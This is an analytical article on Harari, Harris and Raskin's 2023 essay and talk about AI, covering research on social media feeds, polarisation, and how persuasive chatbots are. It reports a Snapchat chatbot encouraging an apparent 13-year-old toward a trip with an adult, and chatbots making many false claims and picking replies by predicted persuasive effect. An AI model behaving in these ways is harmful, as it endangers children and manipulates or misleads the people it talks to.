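# Harari, Harris and Raskin's March 2023 New York Times essay on AI

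## From the AI Dilemma talk to the essay, March 2023

*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* is an opinion essay about artificial intelligence (AI) by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. The New York Times published it online on 24 March 2023 and gave it the print headline "If We Don't Master A.I., It Will Master Us". They argue that AI has mastered language, on which human culture rests, and that humanity has already lost one encounter with a weaker kind of AI, through social media. They want powerful new models released no faster than societies can safely absorb them. The full online headline, which adds that no blue pills are left, alludes to the film *The Matrix*, in which the hero must choose between a blue pill that preserves a comfortable illusion and a red pill that reveals the truth.

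Harari began as a historian of the Middle Ages and of war. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's profile, *Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*, he later turned to very large questions, such as whether history has a direction. He takes up these questions in the bestsellers *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*. Harris was a design ethicist at Google and, according to his website, appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about the harms of social media. Raskin also appeared in the film. In *I regret it*, he told Masters of Scale that he regretted inventing infinite scroll in 2006, because it spares users the click to the next page and so removes a natural place to stop. Harris and Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that wants technology to serve people's interests. Both had criticised social media for years before they turned to language models, and the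 essay treats language models largely as a repeat of social media.

A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, answer questions and converse. The essay's example is GPT-4. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-4*, describes two stages of training. The model first learns to predict the next word in a document, using text from the internet and from licensed sources. Its answers at that point may be far from what the user wanted, so OpenAI then adjusts its behaviour using human feedback.

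A feed algorithm is the software that chooses and orders the posts each social media user sees. It can simply put the newest post first, but Harari, Harris and Raskin worry about algorithms that rank posts by how strongly the user is likely to respond. The study *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) helps to show why this can work against the user. It models a feed that maximises engagement and one that maximises the user's welfare. Both put the most interesting posts first. But once the next post is no longer worth the user's time, the welfare feed shows something dull enough to make the user leave, while the engagement feed carries on.

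Harris and Raskin asked for slower deployment and said explicitly that they were not asking anyone to stop research. Deployment is the point at which a system goes into operation, and the glossary in *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI, uses the word the same way. Releasing a chatbot to the public or building one into a messaging app is deployment, but training a model in a laboratory is not.

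### The talk of 9 March

The essay grew out of a slide presentation called "The AI Dilemma". According to the Center for Humane Technology's retrospective, *The AI Dilemma*, people inside the AI industry had come to the Center with their concerns. Harris and Raskin turned these concerns into slides and, according to the Center's podcast page for *The AI Dilemma*, showed them to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The public later saw the version given in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. The Center's video note, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), describes the event as a private gathering of "leading technologists and decision-makers" with influence over the future of large language models. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the speakers.

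Harris and Raskin built the talk on three rules of technology:

1. A new technology creates a new class of responsibilities. Raskin's example was privacy, which needed no legal protection until mass-produced cameras came onto the market.
2. If the technology confers power, it starts a race.
3. Without coordination, the race ends in tragedy, and no single player can stop it.

Harris and Raskin used social media as their worked example. Companies raced for attention and engineers set their software to maximise engagement, which led to addiction, polarisation and false news that nobody had intended. They called this humanity's "first contact" with AI, and described the technology as "curation AI" because it only selected what people had made. Large language models were the "second contact", this time with "creation AI". They expected this contact to bring a "race to intimacy", in which companies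 compete to supply the chatbot that a person confides in most.

The rule about coordination explains why they didn't simply appeal to one company's conscience. A firm that held back alone would lose its place to the others, so they wanted a negotiated agreement. Their precedent was nuclear weapons, since countries had signed test-ban treaties and only nine had the bomb. Harris conceded that AI would be much harder to contain, because few countries can get the uranium for a weapon, whereas AI is more like calculus, available to everyone.

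The talk was about the race among a handful of companies to release language models as fast as possible. Harris said that Facebook had taken four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT had taken two months. Microsoft had added its chatbot to the Windows 11 taskbar the week before the talk. Raskin set aside the scenario the speakers called the "AGI apocalypse," though he said it was a real concern. In that scenario, AI becomes smarter than people across a broad range of tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), starts to improve itself, and then carries out some human wish in a disastrous way.

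This disclaimer fits awkwardly with the rest of the talk. Harris opened with a survey figure on the chance that humans go extinct because they cannot control AI, and he returned to it near the end. Such an extinction is much closer to the scenario the speakers had set aside than to anything a chatbot in a taskbar might do.

### GPT-4 and the essay's argument

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, five days after the talk and ten days before the essay. It scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) described the release as the latest move in a fast competition among technology companies, more or less the race Harris and Raskin had described. In their San Francisco talk, they had discussed GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The essay could cite this newer, stronger model, and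 it names GPT-4 as the level of power from which caution should begin.

The argument of Harari and colleagues runs in six steps:

1. Many experts see a grave risk. Half of the researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.
2. Language underlies culture and institutions. Myths, laws, money, nations and computer code all emerge from it, so the authors call it the "operating system" of human culture.
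3. AI now commands language, in which they include sounds and images. It could therefore turn out political speeches and holy books, and form close relationships with people. Since people know most of the world through stories that others tell them, whoever makes the stories has great power over them.
4. A weaker AI has already done damage. Feed algorithms wrote nothing, yet the authors blame them for polarisation, poorer mental health and the unravelling of democracy.
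5. Harms become hard to undo after entanglement, the authors' word for a technology becoming so built into politics, business and daily life that nobody can easily pull it out. Everyone knows the downside of social media, they write, and it remains unaddressed for this reason.
6. World leaders should therefore buy time, before society comes to depend on the new models, and use it to modernise institutions that date from the 19th century.

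The argument depends least on the survey, which concerns future systems and outright catastrophe, while the rest is about language models already on the market and what they might do to public life. A reader who thinks the extinction figure worthless could still accept everything from the second step on. The argument depends much more on entanglement. If a society could release a technology, watch what went wrong and then repair it, there would be little reason to slow down beforehand. Harari, Harris and Raskin also rely on entanglement when they discuss AI's benefits. They freely grant these, including cures for cancer, but say that a tall building of benefits is no use if its foundation gives way.

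The inference from social media to language models has a gap. Harari, Harris and Raskin argue that feeds did harm because companies set them to maximise engagement. A language model has no such built-in target, and Harris acknowledged in the talk that the second contact was "not even optimizing for anything particularly". Harris and Raskin instead attributed the harm in the talk to the race to intimacy and to misuse, such as automated scams and blackmail. In the essay, the three write only that business as usual will again turn the new abilities to profit and power. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about companies more than about the technology, and a company that sells subscriptions may not want the same things as one that sells advertisements.

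### What the essay kept, dropped and added

Much of the essay is the talk in shorter form. Four of its comparisons and replies come almost directly from San Francisco.

| Shared element | Harris and Raskin, 9 March | Harari and colleagues, 24 March |
|---|---|---|
| The plane | Would you board if half its engineers saw a 10% chance of a crash? | The same question, now the opening lines |
| Two contacts | "Curation AI", then "creation AI" | The same two contacts, without the labels |
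| Drug testing | Makers of drugs and aircraft test first; AI makers should too | Drug makers again, with biotech laboratories in place of aircraft |
| "Won't we lose to China?" | Reckless deployment is what would make the West lose; export controls also help | The point about deployment only |

In the talk, the speakers also described language as an operating system and credited the idea to Harari. They said a non-human that could tell persuasive stories would be like an unpatched security hole in humanity's operating system.

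The essay left out most of the technical case. Raskin had explained that since 2017 a design called the transformer had let researchers treat almost anything as language. An image becomes a row of patches, a sound becomes a row of tiny fragments, and the model predicts the missing piece. Progress in one field then became progress in all of them. The speakers called the resulting systems "Gollems", a name that does not appear in the essay. It plays on "generative large language multimodal models" and on the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life.

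The essay also leaves out emergent abilities, which are skills that appear as a model grows although nobody trained it for them. Harris and Raskin's examples in the talk were arithmetic, answering questions in Persian, and guessing what another person is thinking. They said the latest model was almost as good at the last of these as a nine-year-old, and that no one could predict when such skills would arrive. Five days later, OpenAI announced GPT-4 and said it had forecast how well the model would predict the company's internal code, based on models that used a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had also forecast GPT-4's success rate on some programming problems, but said other capabilities were still hard to predict.

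The essay also omits the talk's claims about self-improving AI. Raskin had cited models that generate their own training data and keep whatever raises their test scores, and another model that made a quarter of the code it worked on two and a half times faster. "Nukes don't make stronger nukes", Raskin said, but AI makes stronger AI. The essay keeps only a remark about the "exponential speed" of development and gives no evidence for it.

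The Snapchat demonstration was probably the most concrete part of the talk. Posing as a 13-year-old, Raskin had told the app's new chatbot about a planned trip with a partner 18 years older. The chatbot responded with encouragement and advice despite obvious signs of grooming. Forbes ran a story on it on 11 March, so it was not obscure by the time the essay came out. The essay leaves it out, and so has no example of a language model harming, or nearly harming, a particular person.

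Two policy proposals that Harris and Raskin had made in the talk a fortnight earlier are also missing from the essay. One was a customer check, which would require a company to know who was getting access to a new model before handing it over. The other would make developers liable for damage done by a model that leaked. In *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'*, a report for Fortune on the day the essay was published, Mollman (2023) remarked that Harari, Harris and Raskin offered no specific ideas on regulation or legislation.

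The essay replaces all this with philosophy. It refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners take shadows on a wall for the real world; Descartes's demon, an imagined deceiver that feeds a mind false experiences; and Maya, the veil of illusion in Buddhist thought. Harari, Harris and Raskin warn that AI might draw a similar curtain over humanity, and that people might never tear it away or even notice it. This makes the danger more serious, since people can't repair a harm they can't see. It also makes the warning very hard to test, because a perfect illusion would leave no evidence of itself. The essay's more modest claim, which can be checked, is that social media feeds have already left people more divided and more often wrong about plain facts, such as who won an election.

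The election forecast changed as well. In the talk, Harris and Raskin said that "2024 will be the last human election". They explained that people might still stand as candidates, but as figureheads, and that the side with more computing power would win. AI would write the messages, test them on the whole population, and run bots that spent years befriending voters to persuade them. In the essay, this became a single sentence saying that by 2028 the US presidential race "might no longer be run by humans". The timetable is the same, since 2028 is the first presidential election after 2024. But "will" has become "might", and the explanation is gone, so it is unclear what would make the forecast true. For example, if campaign staff used AI for most of their writing, readers could disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

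### Reception of the talk

Journalists were writing about the presentation two weeks before the essay appeared. The Center for Humane Technology's *Press & Media* list has two articles dated 10 March. One, in The Information, reported on the Washington audience under the headline "'Your Dreams Are No Longer Safe'", apparently a reference to Raskin's claim that AI would soon decode dreams from brain scans. The other was a Wired column by the technology writer Steven Levy, "How to Start an AI Panic". Harris and Raskin appeared on NBC News on 22 March, and the Center released the video of the talk on 5 April. The video has since passed 3.6 million views. The Center credits the talk with informing policy discussions and prompting safety teams inside the companies to press harder, though it offers no evidence for the second claim.

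Levy agreed that companies should be thoughtful about how they roll out AI, but *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published by Techdirt, quotes his complaint that it is "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse". Techdirt was harsher and counted Harris among people whose product is AI panic. That charge is about motive and doesn't address the argument. Levy's point is harder to dismiss. Techdirt quotes the presentation's opening line as a claim that AI is to "everything else" what nuclear weapons are to the physical world. In San Francisco the speakers gave a narrower version, credited to Harari, about "the virtual and symbolic world". An audience that had just heard the broad version, or the extinction figure, could understandably have missed the statement that the talk was not about the apocalypse. The essay opens with the plane analogy and omits that statement.

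## Social media as the first contact with AI

Harari and colleagues wrote that "Social media was the first contact between A.I. and humanity, and humanity lost". They were referring to the algorithms that select what users see in their feeds, and argued that even this "primitive" AI was enough to increase polarisation, undermine mental health and unravel democracy.

Harari, Harris and Raskin made a strong claim when they used the word "sufficient". They blamed the software itself for American political anger, which leaves little role for cable television, politicians or users. It is easier to believe that feeds added something to that anger.

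The essay linked to three pieces of evidence. Two were Wall Street Journal reports on Facebook's internal research, from 2020 and 2021. According to the headlines, Facebook knew that it encouraged division and that Instagram was toxic for teenage girls. Such reports are good evidence of what staff believed and what executives did about it. They are weaker evidence that the platforms caused harm, because a company can learn that its users feel bad without learning how they would have felt without Instagram. The third link was to an NBC News report on a Monmouth University poll, in which 61% of Republicans still believed that Joe Biden had not won the 2020 election fairly. The poll shows how common the belief was but not where it came from, and Republicans had also heard it from Donald Trump.

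### How a feed could divide people

The supposed mechanism starts with an engagement target, such as clicks, comments, shares or time spent. The software estimates how likely the user is to respond to each post and puts the most likely ones at the top. The user responds to some of them, often the ones that fit the user's politics. The software counts each response as a sign of interest and shows more of the same. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, call this loop a major hypothesis about how feeds polarise people and describe the evidence as mixed.

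The loop also affects the people who write the posts. Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, suggest that the largest effects may come from this, as politicians and publishers learn which posts spread and make more of them. Iyer had worked for over four years on Facebook's effects on society. He and Schroeder report that the company eventually gave comments and shares less weight in its ranking, after its own tests linked such changes to fewer reports of bullying and fewer views of misinformation.

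Outside researchers can observe parts of this mechanism. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that posts in X's algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in a chronological feed. The link between engagement and hostility is less certain. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, a feed that maximises engagement would show people more political posts without favouring hostile ones. But Iyer and Schroeder cite earlier research in which divisive posts were often highly engaging.

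### Polarisation

Most of the experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. The largest took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns both, let academics change the feeds of consenting users. Meta's researchers joined the team, but the academics had the final say on what the team published.

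Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes two of these experiments, both led by the political scientist Andrew Guess and each about three months long. In one, with about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, some users got the newest posts first while others kept the usual algorithm. Those with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation did not change significantly. In the other experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users, Guess's team removed every reshared post from some people's feeds. Polarisation did not change in that experiment either.

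Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea of the echo chamber, in which people grow more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. Their three-month experiment included 23,377 Facebook users. Posts from like-minded sources made up 54% of what the control group saw, and the researchers cut this to 36% for the treatment group. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of people's answers from the average). The change they tested was fairly narrow, however, and hardly altered the tone of what people read. Uncivil posts made up 2.81% of the treatment group's feed, compared with 3.15% in the control group.

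The timing of the 2020 experiments is also a problem. Meta introduced 63 emergency election measures from around early November, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2026). In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Guess's team did not account for temporary changes Meta had made to Facebook's feed to slow false claims of voter fraud. Those changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, Courthouse News reported, and Facebook dropped them the following March. For part of the experiment, Guess's team was therefore comparing the newest-first feed with an algorithm modified to limit misinformation, so the result may understate the effect of the ordinary algorithm.

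Researchers have since found ways to experiment on X without the company's help. In a study published in Science in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024 and gave them a browser extension that re-sorted their X feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged any post with at least four. The participants used X normally for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

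The people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer, on a thermometer from 0 to 100, than a control group did. The people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each effect to about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan animosity. The estimates are rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming. The final survey came a day after the experiment, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted.

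Unlike Piccardi's team, which tested a ranking of its own design, Gauthier and colleagues tested the one X actually used. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on affective polarisation, but switching it on moved people's opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy and news questions. For example, users who switched to it were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

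Switching the algorithm off did not move anyone back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing afterwards. This makes the 2020 results harder to interpret, because taking an algorithm away from people who have used it for years may come too late to reveal what it did to them. However, the users who began on the newest-first feed had chosen it, and they may have differed from everyone else in ways the researchers could not measure.

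Hostile posts can make people feel colder towards the other side, but none of these teams found that a platform's own ranking had this effect within a few weeks or months.

A larger effect on society could still exist. As Iyer and Schroeder note, the participants in the 2020 experiments went on living among friends, relatives, politicians and journalists whose feeds had not changed. If feeds polarise a country by changing how its politicians campaign, that affects everyone in the experiment, so comparing participants with each other would miss it. Three months is also a short time to change attitudes that people may have held for decades, and Nyhan and colleagues say their design could not capture effects that build up over years. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give social media to some whole communities and keep it from others for a long time.

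But an experiment that could not have detected an effect is not evidence that the effect exists. Gauthier and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarised. This is some evidence that social media polarises people, but it does not show that the algorithm is responsible. Iyer and Schroeder believe that partisan content can polarise a society, but they concede that nobody can fully separate the influence of social media from that of, say, cable news.

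### Mental health and the 2026 verdicts

The experiments on X offer little support for the claim about mental health. Gauthier and colleagues found that an index of wellbeing was 0.033 standard deviations worse after the algorithm was switched on, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.344). In Piccardi's experiment, people who saw more hostile posts rated their anger about five points higher out of 100 while scrolling, but there was no significant difference in the final survey.

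Both teams studied adults on a platform known for politics, and the average age in Gauthier's sample was about 50. Their results are therefore weak evidence about teenage girls on Instagram, the subject of one of the reports that Harari, Harris and Raskin linked to.

Two American juries considered harm to children more directly in March 2026. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that California jurors blamed the two companies for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. They awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and made Meta responsible for 70%. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported that the jurors found the companies negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. The woman, by then 20, had testified that she became addicted as a child and that this worsened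 her mental health, according to Newsday (2026). Google told Good Morning America that it would appeal and that YouTube, which it owns, is not a social media site.

A day earlier, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it had learned about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the $375 million penalty was the maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. Meta said it would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

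The California jury found it more probable than not that the companies' negligence had harmed one woman. The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, but it is not an estimate of how many other children the platforms have harmed or how badly. The size of the New Mexico penalty is even less useful for estimating that harm, because it depends on the number of breaches of a consumer law, which include misleading people about safety. With these verdicts, courts have begun to address the downside of social media, which the essay said entanglement had left unaddressed.

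### Democracy and the objection about cause

The claim about democracy is the hardest of the three to test, because "unraveled" does not name anything a researcher can measure. Nyhan and colleagues came closest when they asked people about election misconduct, the electoral system and respect for election norms, and they found no measurable effect on any of these views. Guess's team found that people who saw no reshared posts ended up knowing less about the news, which counts against the view that viral posts mainly misinform.

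*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), which covers all active American adults on both platforms, found that the average user saw relatively little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and that exposure was highly concentrated. Its field experiment found no effects on attitudes. The University of Technology Sydney criticizes the study for counting only sources that fact-checkers had caught repeatedly publishing misinformation. It cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. COVID vaccines are the only subject on which anyone has compared the two.

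Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithmic feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than its chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often. This meaningfully changes who informs people about politics, but it doesn't establish whether democracy is damaged. None of these experiments measured how feeds affect the conduct of politicians, parties or newspapers, where much of the damage would presumably occur.

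Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology and the press, objected to this kind of claim in Techdirt's 2023 article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She wrote that in both the AI Dilemma talk and *The Social Dilemma*, "causation is asserted as a fact" despite inconclusive research and the many other influences in a complicated society. The objection applies equally to the essay, which asserts causation with the word "sufficient" and supports it with three links.

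Harris and Raskin had anticipated something like this in the talk, where Raskin warned that people would demand to see the harm from AI. He compared this to social media, where it is very hard to show that a specific post did a specific bad thing to someone. He was right about single posts, but this does not answer Weiss-Blatt. Researchers have shown that smoking causes cancer, even though doctors cannot say which cigarette gave a patient the disease. Guess and Nyhan did not need to find one bad post, because they changed whole feeds for thousands of people. The lawyers in New Mexico did not need to find one either. Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the state sued Meta over how it had designed and maintained its products.

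On this evidence, Weiss-Blatt's objection is fair. Feeds change what people see and can shift some political opinions, and hostile posts can make partisans like the other side a little less. These effects are reason for concern, but they are much less than the essay claimed.

### From curation AI to creation AI

The essay's warning about language models could hold even if social media was a weaker case of first contact with AI than the essay claims. The warning depends only on whether the conditions that made social media harmful are present again, and some of them are.

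The race between companies carries over most clearly from social media to AI. The profit motive does too, though not necessarily in the same form. Giansiracusa (2023), a mathematician who published a long critique of the essay the day after it appeared, objected to its question of whether humanity can align AI to "our benefit". He replied that chatbots would be "plenty aligned with the profits of the tech giants", much as feed algorithms were, and that the problem is whose benefit they serve. His account is more precise than the essay's because he identifies who would misuse AI and why.

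The idea of entanglement applies less well to chatbots. Harris argued in the talk that social media holds children's identity hostage, since a teenager with no Snapchat or Instagram account is shut out by friends who have one. It is hard to leave unless the friends leave too. A chatbot is easier to leave in this respect, because it works just as well for someone whose friends have never used it. If societies become entangled with chatbots, it will probably happen in another way, such as employers building them into everyday work.

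Chatbots and social media feeds also receive different feedback. A feed algorithm gets better at holding people's attention because it records every response. Giansiracusa pointed out that Google can predict which advertisements a person is likely to click, whereas GPT-4 could not predict how a conversation with him would affect his actions in the real world. OpenAI did use human feedback to adjust GPT-4's answers, but that feedback rated the answers and did not record what readers did next. A company could start recording this and use it to set something like the old engagement target. A private chat also has no audience, so politicians and publishers cannot learn from it what to post next. On social media, what they learned from audience reactions may have had the largest effects.

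Harm from AI may be easier to trace than harm from social media, though Raskin expected it to be just as elusive. In his own Snapchat demonstration, the chatbot encouraged a supposed 13-year-old to go on a trip with an adult. The transcript contains each bad reply, and the company cannot say that another user wrote them.

Giansiracusa also doubted that there were two separate contacts. He noted that social media companies already relied heavily on language models, such as Facebook's RoBERTa, and suggested that the essay should have called the second contact "chatbots". The disagreement is partly a matter of definition, since RoBERTa analyses text and cannot hold a conversation. But his example does show that the same technology can serve both uses of AI, "curation" and "creation". Although Giansiracusa disputed many of the essay's details, he said he fully agreed with its passage on social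 media, which experiments have since tested more heavily than any other part.

In Piccardi's experiment, a language model did the curating. When it moved hostile posts lower in the feed, people felt slightly warmer towards their opponents. The researchers found no significant drop in time spent, likes or reshares, though a larger study might find a small one. If these results hold for a whole platform, a company could make its feed less hostile with little loss of engagement, and competition for attention would be a poor excuse for not doing so.

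## AI's mastery of language and the evidence since 2023

Harari and colleagues thought language models were more dangerous than feed algorithms because the models write the words themselves, and language is "the operating system of human culture". A feed algorithm can only choose among things that people have already made.

Harari, Harris and Raskin argue that a border, a company or a banknote, unlike a river, works only because many people accept the same story about it, which they learn through language. Whoever produces a society's stories can therefore, in their view, change the laws, religions and money that depend on them, just as someone who can alter a computer's operating system can alter every program that runs on it. The essay applies this to democracy, which it describes as a conversation that breaks down once someone hacks its language. Harari restated the argument alone in The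 Economist in April 2023.

The comparison makes institutions sound easier to rewrite than they are. A chatbot might convince someone that banknotes are worthless, but that person can still spend them, and probably will, because shops still take them. Courts and police also enforce laws that some people disagree with. To change an institution, AI would have to change many people's minds about the same thing for long enough that they acted on it.

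The essay also does not separate four claims: that AI writes fluently, that it persuades people, that it will produce much of human culture, and that it could trap people in illusions or direct what they do. Giansiracusa accepted that GPT-4 is fluent but objected that fluency is not manipulation. He pointed out that Donald Trump could see how a crowd reacted to his words and how his supporters acted afterwards, whereas GPT-4 got no such feedback.

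Harris and Raskin had described a way round this in the talk, with a thought experiment they called "AlphaPersuade". The name recalls AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human players of the board game Go, partly by playing against itself. AlphaPersuade would practise persuasion instead, and its trainers would score it on its success. If someone could build such a system, Giansiracusa's objection would apply to GPT-4 as OpenAI released it, but not to language models in general.

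### How persuasive chatbots are

GPT-4, the essay's example, was not an exceptional persuader in a 2025 study. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person faced either GPT-4 or another participant, and some opponents received basic facts about them, such as their age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between two humans. Without them, its lead over humans was small enough to be due to chance. The humans were ordinary participants, so this result is some way short of the "superhuman efficiency" that the essay warned about.

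Newer models did better. In experiments that Nature published in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the US sample had 2,306 people, and participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Waldron reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of adverts tested in the previous two elections. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The effect may have been smaller in the US because most Americans already knew a lot about Donald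 Trump.

The largest experiments covered policies instead of candidates. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. A typical set-up moved them 9.4 points further than a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start.

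*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who are good at persuasion, a comparison missing from the results above. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to prepare for about eight hours and offered cash bonuses. The debaters moved people 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm were 5.9 points less persuasive than AI. The researchers also estimated individual scores for 275 laypeople and debaters, and none was above the AI average.

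Harari, Harris and Raskin asked what would happen if computers became as unbeatable in politics as they are in chess. Giansiracusa called this a huge leap because chess, unlike politics, has rules that define winning. Hackenburg's team scored persuasion, and AI now outperforms people in typed conversation. But shifting a stranger's position on a scale is only part of politics, and the part a computer can most easily practise.

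### What makes them persuasive

The 2025 experiments in the UK also show which changes to a model matter most.

| Change to the model | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (open models, which anyone can download) | 2.3 |
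| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal data about the user | 0.4 |

Choosing replies by their predicted effect comes fairly close to AlphaPersuade. Hackenburg's team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. So developers can supply the feedback that Giansiracusa said was missing. But commercial models gained only slightly, and the system did not improve by playing against itself. The team thinks a less restricted version would probably do better.

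AI persuaded people mostly with facts, or with claims that looked like facts. In the 2025 experiments, each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. AI's advantage over the debaters also seems to come from writing more and replying faster. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

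Personal data added much less to AI's persuasiveness than many people feared. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal facts than without them, but their September 2026 *Author Correction* showed that the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07). Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results count against the essay's picture of an AI that finds and exploits each person's weaknesses. Harari went further than the essay in July 2026, when he told Jiménez Barca, in *Yuval Noah Harari*, that AI "could be a great manipulative psychopath". The chatbots that changed the most opinions instead presented people with a lot of information.

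Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate overall. In the most persuasive set-ups, however, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and got 29.7% of them wrong, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% wrong on average. False claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. David Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 papers, suspects that a model pushed to give more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones. In all three countries, Lin's team found that the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

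In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the listener felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). This gives some support to the essay's fear of illusions that nobody can see. A chatbot's false claim could quite easily go unnoticed during the conversation, although the listener might still hear it contradicted the next day.

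Most of the persuasion wore off. About a third of the effect in Lin's US experiment remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). For GPT-4o in the UK experiments, between 36% and 42% remained. In the longest follow-up, which Hackenburg and colleagues conducted five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Discussing the news with a chatbot every day might affect someone much more than one conversation, but these experiments did not test that.

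### From paid conversations to political campaigns

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate whether voters receive a message from whether they accept it, because voters can close a chatbot's window while participants in experiments are paid to talk to it. In their surveys of 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign adverts. Including the cost of getting voters' attention, they estimated that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. Even so, they did not think chatbots posed much of a threat to democracy yet, because a campaign can easily buy more adverts but cannot easily find more voters who want to argue with a chatbot.

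Chatbots have since improved at the second step, persuading the voter. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven newer models, taken together, outperformed standard campaign adverts. But a better argument doesn't help a campaign if the voter never starts the conversation. Chatbots that people already use for other things may pose a greater political danger, since nobody has to persuade people to open them.

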